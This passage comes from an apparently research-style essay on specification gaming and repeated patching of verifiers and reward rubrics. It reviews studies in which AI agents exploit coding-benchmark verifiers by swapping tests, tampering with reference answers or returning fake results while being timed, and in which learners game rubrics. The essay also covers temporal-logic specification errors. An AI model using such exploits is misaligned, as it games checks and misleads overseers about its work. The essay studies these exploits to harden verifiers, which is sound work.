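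Informed attacks also did much better than uninformed ones on KernelBench and SETA. On KernelBench, the three testers' uninformed attacks succeeded at most 1.9% of the time after patching, but their informed attacks succeeded 44% to 81% of the time. So the 0% in the earlier KernelBench study probably depended on keeping the verifier hidden, although the two teams patched separately and had different verifiers. On SETA, uninformed attacks still succeeded 20% to 35% of the time, and informed attacks 66% to 74%.

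The relevant figure depends on whether the tasks are used for testing or training. Zhong and colleagues argue that agents normally don't see the verifier in either case, which seems right for a single test. But training gives an agent many attempts, with a reward after each, so it could learn what the verifier accepts without reading the code. The risk in training may therefore lie somewhere between the two columns. Neither study tested this by training an agent on its patched tasks.

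### One large repair or many small ones

Collecting many exploits first and patching them all together would take less work. Zeng and colleagues tried this on the same 102 tasks, collecting up to 15 successful attacks on each separated verifier, in at most 45 attempts, and then having the fixer write one repair.

They also tested both methods with and without three checks on each patch, called gates. In the first, a reviewing model rejects patches that weaken a test or change what the task requires. In the second, every stored honest solution must pass the new verifier. In the third, a model that hasn't seen the verifier must solve the task honestly from scratch. These gates are a fuller version of the test P1 passed when it rejected the toss and accepted the carry. The figures are again for Opus 5, in percent of attempts.

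| Method | Legitimate pass rate | Uninformed attacks | Informed attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One repair, with gates | 93.8 | 24.5 | 83.3 |
| One repair, without gates | 83.0 | 18.6 | 72.5 |
| Up to 15 rounds, with gates | 91.2 | 12.1 | 63.1 |
| Up to 15 rounds, without gates | 71.2 | 7.5 | 57.5 |

Repeated patching with gates beat the single repair with gates by 20 points against informed attackers. Some of that gap may be due to higher spending, since the full loop cost about $1.45 per task in model fees and the single repair about $0.24. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the comparison. Still, the loop had brought informed attacks down to 76.8% after two rounds, with at most six attacks per task, compared with up to 45 for the single repair. That suggests it helps to see how an attacker responds to a patch.

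### Patches that rejected honest solutions

Without gates, attack success was lower in both methods, but the verifiers also rejected far more legitimate work. In the 15-round loop, the legitimate pass rate had dropped to 74.8% by round 2. No single gate accounts for the 20-point difference at the end. Removing the stored solutions lowered the rate by less than four points, and removing either of the other gates did not lower it, so the gates seem to catch many of the same faults.

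One rejected patch shows why testing against stored solutions wasn't enough. The task was to write a program that classifies images from the command line. The fixer shortened the list of files sent to the verifier, and all 11 stored solutions still passed. Then a fresh solver wrote a legitimate program that needed a file missing from the new list, and the program failed. The fixer restored that file and kept the rest of the patch.

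The earlier KernelBench loop had the same problem on a larger scale. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had checked patches only against KernelBench's own reference solution. The task instructions show agents a standard way of submitting custom code, but the reference solution doesn't use it, so the fixer could block that method without failing the check. By round 5 the verifier rejected every honest solution that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 had written. After the loop finished, the researchers showed the fixer an honest solution that failed and asked it to relax the checks responsible. They then made the same changes to the verifiers from earlier rounds. The table shows results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, in percent.

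| Verifier | Attacks with published exploits | Uninformed attacks | Legitimate pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 62 | 76 | 98 |
| Round 5, as the loop left it | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 5, relaxed | 41 | 61 | 98 |
| Round 8, as the loop left it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 8, relaxed | 0 | 0 | 98 |
| Round 13, as the loop left it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 13, relaxed | 0 | 0 | 98 |

An attack success rate of zero means little if the verifier rejects every solution. At round 5, most of the apparent protection against Gemini 3.1 Pro came from checks that also blocked honest solutions. The relaxed verifier let through 17% of Gemini's attacks after five rounds, compared with 2% after two. But relaxing the round-5 verifier didn't raise Opus 4.7's success rate. From round 8 on, the relaxed verifiers blocked every test attack and passed almost all honest solutions, so the over-restriction was unnecessary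 by then.

The loop nearly fixed the fault by itself. In round 11 the fixer tried an honest solution of its own, saw the solution fail, and narrowed one check, which raised the legitimate pass rate to 94% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 22% for Opus 4.7. But in the next two rounds it copied the broad check back from patches shared from other tasks.

On Terminal Bench, a language model did attempt each patched task honestly, but the legitimate pass rate still fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. One task asked the agent to debug a logistic regression, a standard statistical model. The fixer added tests that compared the submission's gradients, the quantities that guide the fitting, with a reference. These tests caught agents that had faked the signs of a successful fit, but they also rejected honest solutions that had changed the objective in a sensible way. The solver only has to find one solution that still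 works, so a patch can block other valid solutions unnoticed.

Patches can help an attacker. In one variant of the Terminal Bench experiment, the hacker couldn't read the verifier but the fixers still shared patches. The success rate for published exploits rose from 42.9% to 50.7%, excluding attempts that had really solved the task. Zhong and colleagues think this hacker never tried exploits of that kind, so the fixers never patched against them, while the patches for other exploits added machinery that the published ones could use.

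A few tasks could not be fixed by patching the verifier. One asked the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, which makes the contents harder to recover. Inside the container, a file that was overwritten and then deleted looks the same afterwards as one that was only deleted. The verifier therefore can't check for the overwriting, just as the parcel robot's specification can't cover the parcel's contents when it has no proposition for them, even though its writers care about them.

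### Patching the reward while a model learns

In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on patched specifications. Their main tasks are requests from clinicians, such as drafting a discharge summary, which have no answer key. One language model writes the requests and a rubric for each, and the rubric is used to reward the model in training (the learner). Machine-written rubrics are easy to exploit because an answer can often earn the points by naming every expected topic without giving the facts.

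The system attacks each rubric before the learner sees it. An adversary reads the rubric and writes an answer that should earn as many points as possible while being as useless as possible. The same model also writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. If s is the score that a judge gives under the rubric, the exploit's lead is

Δ = s(exploit) − s(honest).

The rubric passes only if the honest answer is ahead by at least 0.20. Nearly 99% of the machine-written rubrics failed. A model then rewrites the task and rubric together, and the system keeps the rewrite only if a new attack has a smaller lead. After at most two rewrites, the task goes into training, even if the adversary can still beat it.

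In the run with the smaller, nine-billion-parameter learner, the system rewrote 2,796 tasks. The average lead fell from 0.43 to 0.01, and the honest answer led on a third of the tasks, up from almost none. Only 22% reached the required margin. The lead was bound to fall because the system discarded every rewrite that didn't reduce it. The size of the fall is more informative, although choosing rewrites by their measured results will have exaggerated it somewhat.

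A second patching process runs during training and uses the learner's own answers. The learner writes eight answers to each task, and a model that can't see the rubric sorts them by quality. If the answer with the highest rubric score isn't among the best, and one of the best scored at least 0.15 lower, the system treats the pair as an exploit and a better answer. A model proposes up to five new criteria, and the judge applies each of them to both answers:

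- A criterion that takes points away stays only if the exploit meets it and the better answer doesn't.
- A criterion that adds points stays only if the better answer meets it and the exploit doesn't.

This rule compares one bad answer with one good one, so a criterion can separate the two without capturing what was wrong with the bad one, as F s did in the parcel example.

One task asked for a teaching summary about collarbone injuries in adolescents. The exploit scored 1.00 and the better answer 0.47, because the rubric rewarded broad statements. The patch added a six-point criterion for stating how often one type of dislocation presses on structures in the chest. The rubric already had 19 points, so the new criterion cut the exploit's lead by 6/19, or 0.32. One such criterion can't close a gap of 0.53, so the system may add several at once.

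Over the whole run, the system found 540 such cases and accepted 1,451 criteria, or about 2.7 per case. Each criterion cut the lead by 0.23 on average, so the average patch cut it by about 0.62. The average lead was 0.40, so most patches were probably large enough to put the better answer ahead of the exploit that prompted them. The adversary then attacked the patched rubrics and found a new exploit in 247 of the 293 cases (84%) that had just received their first patch.

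Dai and colleagues see this high rate as partly good news, since a strong adversary gives the next round something to fix. The rate is also the three studies' most direct measurement of how often an exploit remains after one patch, and one nearly always did. The patches were small, though, and a rubric of a few criteria leaves a great deal unspecified.

Learners trained on these rubrics did improve. The test was HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks with rubrics written by physicians, which the learner never trained on. The nine-billion-parameter model scored as follows:

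| Training | Score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.329 |
| Machine-written tasks and rubrics, fixed instructions for writing them | 0.424 |
| The same, with instructions that change as training goes on | 0.506 |
| The same, with the adversary and patches added | 0.533 |

The full method beat the version with fixed instructions by 10.9 points. Most of that gain came from updating the instructions, and the adversary added only 2.7 points. The scores are from the last checkpoint of each run, so the adversary's contribution may be partly due to chance. The larger learner, with 27 billion parameters, improved by 12.4 points over fixed instructions.

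The adversary's finds also feed into the instructions, through a memo of known exploits that goes to the rubric-writing model. After 17 versions the memo told it to avoid verbs such as "mentions" and "discusses" and to require claims that a judge can check. This is closer to teaching the author to write better clauses than to patching them one by one. A separate model writes the memo, and its goal is to reduce the exploits' average lead. That goal has a loophole too, because an easier rubric raises the honest answer's score and so shrinks the lead. Dai and colleagues therefore score each version of the memo by

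g = Δ̄ + 2 · max(0, h − h₀ − 0.02),

where Δ̄ is the average lead, h is the average score of the honest answers and h₀ is that average under the first version. Lower is better, so the second term penalizes a memo under which honest scores climb by more than 0.02. The system did have to undo some versions that had reduced the lead by making rubrics easier.

### What kinds of exploit turned up in training

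Dai and colleagues also used a language model to categorize 12,147 exploits that their learners produced in training, including on legal, financial and scientific tasks. Unlike the attackers in the other studies, these learners had no instructions to cheat.

| What was wrong | Share |
| --- | --- |
| No criterion penalized wrong or unsafe content | 33% |
| Loose wording credited a passing mention, or refused a correct answer in other words | 29% |
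| Nothing, because the supposedly better answer was no better | 17% |
| A criterion was wrong, out of date or allowed only one of several reasonable choices | 14% |
| A criterion asked for evidence that the judge couldn't check, and the exploit invented some | 6% |
| The rubric gave no points for something the task required | 1% |

The largest group is the rubric version of F d. Each criterion rewards something the authors wanted, but nothing in the rubric rules out the harm that comes with it. In a report on entering a new market, for example, the exploit counted the entire market as the company's own revenue and scored 0.68, while the better answer scored 0.32.

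The 17% are acceptable answers that the system took for exploits, not exploits that bad patches caused. The paper's summary calls them "incorrect fixes", but its appendix defines the category as pairs in which the model comparing the answers picked the wrong one. A patch based on such a pair would push the rubric the wrong way. Dai and colleagues conclude that a loop should verify an exploit before patching it. In the legal and financial run, the share of these pairs rose from 19% in the first half of training to 30% in the second.

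Few exploits came from earlier patches. The auditing model found 44 answers, out of 12,191 cases before exclusions, that had earned points from criteria left over from a previous repair. The researchers left these out of the percentages. The count covers only one way a patch can go wrong, and a new criterion with a factual mistake could fall under the 14% instead.

### How similar was each exploit to the one before?

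The three studies' figures show that new exploits often turn up after a patch, but none of the studies measured whether these are close variants of the old ones, as the Arbital entry predicts. The only evidence on that is a few sequences that Zeng and colleagues describe in detail.

One of them comes from a task to fix a bug in Astropy, a software library for astronomers. The loop began with a separated verifier that received a copy of the whole project folder.

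| Exploit | Patch |
| --- | --- |
| The submission's own tests replace the genuine ones | Copy only the file that the agent should change, and add tests that belong to the verifier |
| The submission disables the library function that the tests use to compare results | Write a separate comparison function for the verifier |
| The submission overwrites the new function | Put the comparisons directly inside the tests |
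| Later submissions invent answers for the test cases, skip tests or end the run early | Check the answers independently, and require every test to run |

The third exploit looks like a nearest unblocked strategy to the second. Both make every comparison succeed, and they differ only in which function they attack. The later exploits also aim to defeat the tests, but in other ways. In the final evaluation, informed attacks by Opus 5 failed on all three attempts against this verifier, but succeeded on all three against the version that had received one large repair, which still depended on the library's comparison function.

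A KernelBench task about averaging a large array produced a different pattern. The first exploit tampered with the stored reference answers, the second copied them, and the third altered the reference program. The fourth returned correct results while the verifier was checking them and quick, empty ones while it was timing the code. The fifth computed the answer once and reused it. These were two groups of related exploits with a jump between them, much as the parcel robot went from the toss to the drop and then to the push. After five patches the hacker found no more exploits and the loop stopped. Opus 5 then beat the verifier by doing the work on the computer's ordinary processor, which the timing tool didn't measure.

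Such sequences can't settle the question, partly because the researchers chose which ones to describe. The loops may also encourage small changes. When an attempt fails, Zhong and colleagues advise the hacker in its prompt that "sometimes a small sidestep" is enough. And since many tasks had several unrelated exploits before anyone patched them, an exploit found after a patch may have been there all along and be unrelated to the last one.

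A proper test would compare consecutive exploits on a task with pairs of exploits that independent attackers found on the same unpatched verifier. If the consecutive exploits were no more alike than the independent pairs, the patches wouldn't be steering the search towards near variants. Most of the data for this comparison already exists, because Zhong and colleagues have released the exploits their loop found, the patched verifiers, and a separate collection of 3,632 exploits from their audit.

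## What new mistakes do added clauses bring?

Some of the patches in those experiments rejected honest solutions, and others gave attackers new mechanisms to exploit. The parcel robot's patches, P1 and P2, have worked better, since each removed the exploit that prompted it and kept the carry. But both clauses could easily have gone wrong, even though each has only two propositions.

### The wrong operator

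Suppose that after the toss, one author tells a colleague that the robot "must release the parcel at the shelf". This could mean that every release happens at the shelf, G(r → s), or that the robot has to release the parcel there at some point, F(r ∧ s). The colleague writes F(r ∧ s).

The clause passes the check that P1 passed. It rejects the toss, in which the only release is far from the shelf, and accepts the carry. The two formulas give different results only on runs that nobody has seen yet.

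| Behaviour | Steps | G(r → s) | F(r ∧ s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toss | 6 | rejects | rejects |
| Drop | 7 | accepts | accepts |
| Push | 8 | accepts | rejects |
| Slide across the gap | 9 | rejects | accepts |
| Carry | 10 | accepts | accepts |

With either formula, the next search returns the drop, and P2 is added. With the correct P1, the search then returns the push. With F(r ∧ s), the push fails because the robot never releases anything, and the shortest run left is the nine-step slide. The gripper opens twice during the slide, once at the gap and once at the shelf. It is low both times, so the slide satisfies P2. The slide also satisfies F(r ∧ s), which requires only one release at the shelf.

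Correcting the mistake is awkward too. Replacing F(r ∧ s) with G(r → s) allows the push again, because only the mistaken clause was blocking it. Keeping both clauses leaves only the carry out of the five runs. The mistaken clause happened to require that the robot let go of the parcel, which was intended but had not been written down.

When the only stored runs are the toss and the carry, replaying them can't expose the mistake, but *mutation* can. A program makes small changes to the clause, such as replacing F with G or ∧ with →, and asks a solver for a run that satisfies only one of the two versions, the original or the altered one. Here the solver might return the slide. If the specification's writers reject it, F(r ∧ s) can't be the clause they want. Ye and colleagues separate different readings of a program in much the same way. The method depends on the right formula being among the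 altered versions.

### How often people get the notation wrong

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, measured how well people understand linear temporal logic. The project began after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker made an error when introducing the notation, and neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed it.

A two-year study surveyed students in a logic course at an American university and researchers who had seen the notation before. The first round, with 90 students, was used to find questions that people got wrong. Later rounds asked people to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

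| Group | People | Formula to English | English to formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students, 2021 | 57 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers, 2021 | 29 | 15% | 28% |
| Students who explained their answers aloud, 2022 | 11 | 24% | 47% |

Adding a clause means translating English into a formula, which was the harder direction for all three groups. The most common error was leaving out a G. In the parcel example, the author would write r → s, which restricts only the first step of the run. The gripper releases nothing at the first step, so every run satisfies the formula. This error is easy to catch because the toss still passes when replayed. Answers that swapped one operator for another, as in F(r ∧ s), were rare.

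Several researchers and students also misused F. Asked to specify that a light is on in exactly one state, they wrote a formula of the form F(r ∧ X G ¬r). This requires only that the light is on in some state and off in every later one, so the light can flash any number of times before that. If the parcel robot's authors used this formula to require exactly one release, it would accept the slide, which has two.

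Students also often wrote G(Red) U ¬Red. This formula is satisfiable under the usual definition of "until", although Greenman and colleagues call it unsatisfiable. A run in which the light is off at the first step satisfies it, because there is no earlier step at which G(Red) would have to hold. The formula requires only that the light be off at the first step. It is still a mistake, but a satisfiability check would not catch it.

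These error rates come from abstract questions about lights and a toy locomotive, which people answered without a solver. Authors who can test their formulas may do better. But the questions were short, and Greenman and colleagues suspect that longer formulas produce other errors. All the students took the same course with the same instructor.

Finite runs cause further confusion because GF p then means only that p is true at the last step, not that it is true infinitely often. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) catalogues errors in both versions of the logic, and *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) describes using such a catalogue in teaching.

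Patch authors also have to judge whether a whole specification allows something bad. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this with *signal temporal logic*, which adds measured quantities and time limits to the notation. For example, a clause can say that the speed stays below two metres per second for the first ten seconds. The study's 62 adult participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, each saw 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. For each case, they had to say whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win and, if not, whether the specification allowed a losing plan or no plan at all.

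The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half the specifications in the pool were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. People did well on valid specifications and badly on those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped there. Someone patching a specification can do the same by checking only that the carry passes.

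Showing the formulas as English text or as a decision tree didn't significantly raise accuracy. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right. Siu and colleagues also found 25 papers that claimed such formulas are easy for people to interpret, none of which had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also titled *STL*, found an accuracy of 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. They found no significant difference between no active learning, active learning, and active learning with feedback. Language models can translate requirements into signal temporal logic, but according to *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025), they make errors too and need close human supervision. The supervisors face the same reading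 task that Siu's participants found hard.

### A clause that forbids too much

With P1 and P2 both correct, the authors still have to deal with the push, which no condition on releases can rule out. What they dislike is that the parcel travels along the floor without anything holding it. They write

P3 = G(m → h)

or "always, if the parcel is moving, the gripper is holding it". P3 rejects the push. It also rejects the toss, the drop and the slide, so it looks like a much better clause than either of the others.

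But it also rejects the carry. When the gripper lets go, the parcel settles slightly on the shelf, and at that step m is true and h is false. None of the five behaviours now satisfies the specification, so the search returns nothing. An empty search is easy to notice, but a real arm would have at least one more option. It could carry the parcel to the shelf, hold it there and never let go, which satisfies F d and all three clauses.

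For the same reason, a solver that looks only at the formula will report that it is satisfiable. To find the conflict, the solver needs to know that the parcel always moves after a release and that the robot has to release it at some point:

G(r → X(m ∧ ¬h)) ∧ F r.

These conditions contradict P3, because m is true and h is false in the step after the release. But someone who had thought of the settling would probably not have written P3. Replaying the carry reveals the problem immediately and requires no knowledge of physics.

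The authors add an exception for movement at the shelf:

P3′ = G(m → (h ∨ s)).

The gripper is still at the shelf while the parcel settles, so the carry now passes. P3′ rejects the toss, the push and the slide because in each of them the parcel moves at some step when the gripper is neither holding it nor at the shelf. P2 rejects the drop. That leaves only the carry, which the search returns.

P3′ can still cause problems where other people can move the parcel. If someone nudges it before the robot arrives, m is true while h and s are false, and the run has failed even though the robot did nothing wrong. The specification is satisfiable and the carry passes, but no controller can guarantee that the specification is met. A realizability check finds this if the model lets the environment control m when the robot isn't touching the parcel. The designers could then assume that nobody else moves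 the parcel, or write a clause that covers only movement the robot causes.

The exception is also too broad. Since s is true at any height, a robot could put the parcel down at the foot of the shelf and then knock it up onto the shelf with a closed gripper.

Once P3′ is in place, P1 seems redundant. Of the five behaviours, P1 rejects the toss and the slide, and P3′ rejects both. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* calls a specification *inherently vacuous* if it can be simplified without changing its meaning. A mutation check tests for this by deleting a clause and looking for a run that only the shorter specification allows. *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz and Shalom, 2020) found that redundant clauses are common in published specifications and that removing them can make synthesis considerably faster.

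P1 is redundant only for these five runs, though. It forbids a run in which the gripper opens away from the shelf and the parcel stays perfectly still, as it might in the regrip. P3′ allows that run, so the authors have to decide whether it is acceptable before deleting P1.

### A clause whose condition never arises

The push evaded P1 and P2 because r was never true. A *vacuity check* detects this by testing, for each clause of the form G(p → q), whether p was ever true in the run. It would flag both clauses for the push.

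Hardware engineers have used vacuity checks since the 1990s. Researchers at IBM's laboratory in Haifa reported in 1997 that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously when engineers first verified a new design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites later studies in which engineers did not regard every detected vacuity as a problem. For example, a rule about what the robot does when a person steps in front of it will never apply in an empty room, so a vacuity flag there does not indicate a mistake.

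Clauses can also make each other vacuous. Certora's *Checking Specifications*, a guide from a maker of verification tools, warns that vacuity in real cases often comes from combinations of requirements. Suppose the parcel robot's authors worry that people will trip over parcels left on the floor, and add G(l → ¬r), "never release while the gripper is low". They forget that l is also true when the gripper lowers the parcel onto the shelf. P2 allows releases only when the gripper is low, so the two clauses together forbid every release. Each clause makes sense by itself, and the specification is still satisfiable, since the robot can hold the parcel on the shelf for ever. A vacuity check on the whole specification would show that r is false in every allowed run. Replaying the carry would also expose the fault.

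In reactive synthesis, a controller can also satisfy a specification by making one of the specification's assumptions false. Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, examined 79 specifications and found that in many of them the system could force the environment to break an assumption. Their tools detect this and find a smallest set of assumptions that cause it.

### Corrections to a forklift's specification

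Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, describe four additions to their specification that they had to correct, one of them twice. The specification was for a robot that carries cargo between stations without hitting obstacles. They developed it over seven versions, used a solver to generate a controller, and ran the controller on a real Lego forklift. A later variant had 9 assumptions and 14 guarantees.

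| Addition | What went wrong | Correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assumption: after a turn, the way is clear at the next step | In a corner, the forklift turned to face another wall and stopped | The way becomes clear eventually. The forklift then turned once and waited for the obstacle to go away, so they rewrote the assumption again |
| Assumption: if the forklift drives forward, it eventually leaves the station | The forklift drove forward, and if it was still at the station, it stopped for ever | They changed the assumption |
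| Guarantee: the forklift picks up cargo at a station and doesn't drop it on the way | No controller could meet the specification | The forklift may leave a station without cargo |
| Assumption: the lift motor reports that it has finished only when the controller is waiting for a report | No controller could meet the specification, because the motor could report twice in a row | No report may directly follow another |

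The forklift that stopped forever exploited the form of the specification. While it stood still, its station sensor couldn't change, so the environment could never satisfy the assumption that the forklift would leave the station. Because that assumption failed, the controller no longer had to deliver anything. Maoz and Ringert found the cause with a tool that labels each of the controller's moves with the clause it serves. That controller had 80 states, and later ones were too large to inspect by hand.

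A realizability check exposed the last two faults in the table, but finding their causes took more work. For the lift motor, the solver produced a counterstrategy with 3,735 states. The program meant for exploring it was too large to compile, so the researchers worked through a text printout. *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications* (Maoz and Shalom, 2021) addresses this difficulty by computing a *core*, a small set of clauses that can't be met together.

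No check on paper would have found the problem with corners. The formula was satisfiable, a controller existed, and Maoz and Ringert had inspected that controller and thought it was fine. They found the fault only when the real robot drove into a corner. Even the finished assumptions could fail in use. In the later variant, a flickering distance sensor broke the assumption that the forklift meets at most two obstacles between stations. The specification then no longer required anything of the controller, and the forklift kept driving forward without stopping at obstacles.

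### Mistakes in the numbers

When a patch is a penalty, its author has to choose a number, and a penalty can apply in the right cases and still be the wrong size. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, spend an hour designing a reward. The goal in the simulated task was for an agent on a small grid to spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, it becomes thirsty at random, and the food and water are in different corners. The designers chose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

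More than half of the participants (53%) submitted a reward that made unintended behaviour optimal for at least some positions of the food and water. Of the 30 rewards, 25 worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave 0.5 points for every step on which the agent was hungry but not thirsty, so if the food was far away, the agent scored highest by staying at the water and going hungry. The parcel robot's penalty of 5 failed in the same way once the shelf was farther away.

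The participants tried about four rewards each, and trying more didn't reliably help. Booth and colleagues retested the rewards with three standard learning algorithms. Of 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had also tried one that did much better with at least one of the algorithms. One participant tried a reward that scored 138,092 with one of these algorithms but submitted one that scored 1,031. The retests didn't use the participants' own choice of algorithm, and a submitted reward may have worked better with that choice. Still, a designer who keeps every version and retests them all before choosing would notice a difference that large.

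Most of this effort was unnecessary. A reward of one point for each step without hunger described the task exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it, but 29 of the 30 still added something to it.

### How errors add up

An added clause can't create an exploit, but it can introduce a fault that someone has to fix, such as a mistyped operator or an overly strict condition. Patches that edit old clauses or change a verifier's code can also create new exploits.

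Suppose the specification starts with L faults, and each patch repairs one fault and introduces q new ones on average. The first L patches bring about qL new faults. Repairing those brings q²L more, and so on. If q is below 1, the expected number of patches is

L + qL + q²L + … = L / (1 − q).

| New faults per patch (q) | Expected patches for 8 faults |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 8 |
| 0.25 | about 11 |
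| 0.5 | 16 |
| 0.8 | 40 |
| 1 or more | no finite number |

The number of patches needed also becomes harder to predict as q grows. If the number of new faults per patch follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare independent events, the standard deviation for eight faults is about 2 patches at q = 0.25 and about 28 at q = 0.8. When q is 1 or more, a lucky team may still finish, but the expected number of patches is infinite.

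The parcel example fits the formula if we count patches instead of exploits. Three correct clauses, P1, P2 and P3′, would have blocked all four exploits, because P1 also blocks the slide. It took four patches because P3 was wrong. So L is 3, one patch in four introduced a new fault, and the formula gives 3 / (1 − 0.25) = 4.

The formula rests on several assumptions:

- The faults are separate and finite in number. A real arm may have endless variants of one exploit.
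- A patch repairs exactly one fault. A broad clause like P3′ can remove several, which shortens the process.
- Somebody finds every fault. The search for exploits doesn't reveal over-restrictions, so the team may stop early with some still in place.
- q stays the same. It could fall as the authors learn from their mistakes. It could also rise, because each new clause has to fit with all the old ones. Five clauses form 10 pairs that could conflict, and 20 clauses form 190.

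If q does rise with the number of clauses and reaches 1, further patches stop making progress on average.

Nobody seems to have measured q. The forklift paper describes five corrections chosen as instructive cases, but it reports that new features "in many cases" made the specification unrealizable, so the true count must be higher. Dai and colleagues found a new exploit in 84% of their newly patched cases, but many of those exploits may have existed before the patch. Lenat remarked that the new tournament rules opened more loopholes than they closed, which amounts to claiming that q was above 1. In the hardening studies, legitimate pass rates often fell after patching, which shows that patches introduce new faults but not how many each patch introduces.

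### What the checks miss

The checks differ in which of the parcel robot's faults they find. In the table, "replay" means running the new specification on the stored toss and carry.

| Fault | Check that finds it | Check that misses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| r → s, with the G left out | replay, vacuity | satisfiability |
| F(r ∧ s) instead of G(r → s) | mutation | satisfiability, vacuity, replay |
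| G(m → h), which forbids the carry | replay | satisfiability of the formula alone |
| G(l → ¬r) together with P2 | vacuity, replay | satisfiability |
| P1 and P2 have no effect on the push | vacuity | replay |
| P3′ where other people can move the parcel | realizability | satisfiability, replay |
| P1 has nothing left to do after P3′ | mutation | all the others |

Each of these checks compares the specification with something someone has supplied, such as a model of the robot or a judgement about a run. Suppose the warehouse installs a conveyor belt that leads to the shelf. The authors would be happy for the robot to put parcels on the belt, but P3′ forbids it, because the parcel would then move while the gripper was neither holding it nor at the shelf. The specification is still satisfiable and realizable, the carry still passes, the toss still fails, and no later search will return a run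 that uses the belt.

A mutation check could reveal the problem by loosening P3′ and showing the authors some of the runs that become possible. But it would find the belt only if the warehouse model included it, and the authors would have to pick out the run involving the belt from many others that P3′ rightly forbids.

Mistakes that people make consistently when writing a specification are even harder to find. Greenman and colleagues point out that a system and its formula can be wrong in the same way, in which case no counterexample will appear. If the people specifying the parcel robot believe that a parcel is safe whenever the gripper is near it, they will write that belief into the clause, judge the replayed runs by it and accept whatever the solver shows them.

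## When can the loop be stopped, and what does stopping show?

With P1, P2 and P3′ in place, the parcel robot's search returns the carry, which the authors accept, so they have nothing left to patch. Whether they should stop depends on how thoroughly anyone has searched for a fifth exploit. A team can stop because a program has checked every behaviour in a finite model, because the adversary has failed several times to find an exploit, or because the budget has run out.

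### The rules in use

The loop in the parcel example can end with a proof, but the proof covers only the five listed behaviours. It doesn't cover a robot knocking the parcel up from the foot of the shelf with a closed gripper, which all the clauses allow.

Proofs about real software have the same limit. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), a paper on the statistics of software testing, gives the example of a hacker who stole $31 million from the blockchain platform Ethereum in July 2017 through a fault in the implementation of a formally verified protocol.

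The loops for AI agents stop when attacks fail. Zhong and colleagues label a verifier "robust against the current hacker" after three failed attempts. Zeng and colleagues also require three failures, but the loop must have accepted at least one repair, and no earlier attack on the current version may have earned the reward. A verifier that the hacker has never beaten therefore faces attacks for all 15 rounds.

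Stopping because the budget has run out supports the weakest conclusion. If the last round ended with a patch, nobody has attacked the patched version. If the checks rejected the patch, the exploit that prompted it still works. But running out of budget can be a better sign than stopping early. In the KernelBench experiment, Zhong and colleagues' best-informed hacker was still finding new exploits after 14 rounds. The version with the least information stopped after two rounds with its verifier deemed robust, but stronger models then beat that verifier.

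### What a run of failures shows

Suppose that every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If p were above the bound, a run of n failures would happen less than one time in twenty.

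| Failed attempts, with no success | 95% upper bound | 3/n |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 49 | 5.9% | 6.1% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Three failures in a row show very little, because an attacker that succeeds half the time will fail three times in a row one time in eight, and every round gives it another chance to do so. If patches left its success rate at 50%, the loop would have a 49% chance of stopping by luck within five rounds. The attempts also aren't quite independent, because the attacker sees its earlier failures.

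More attempts would be affordable. Zeng and colleagues' single large repair cost about $0.24 per task, including up to 45 attacks, so 59 attempts by the same small model should cost less than a dollar, excluding judging.

The bound applies only to one adversary on one task. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 49 uninformed attempts to find the KernelBench exploit that slows down the reference program, which puts its chance of finding it below about 6%, yet the weaker model that could read the source code found it twice. Access to the verifier made an even larger difference in Zeng and colleagues' KernelBench test. Claude Opus 5 made three uninformed attempts on each of 53 patched tasks and never succeeded, which puts its average success rate below about 2%. When it could read the verifier, it beat 47 of the 53.

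Results from many tasks can be pooled, but a pooled result can have more than one explanation. After the loop, Opus 5 failed in all three uninformed attempts on 201 of the 295 tasks that it had beaten beforehand. This could mean that those 201 verifiers no longer have an exploit that it can find. We would also expect this result if Opus 5 could still beat each of the 295 on 12% of attempts, since 295 × 0.88³ is about 201.

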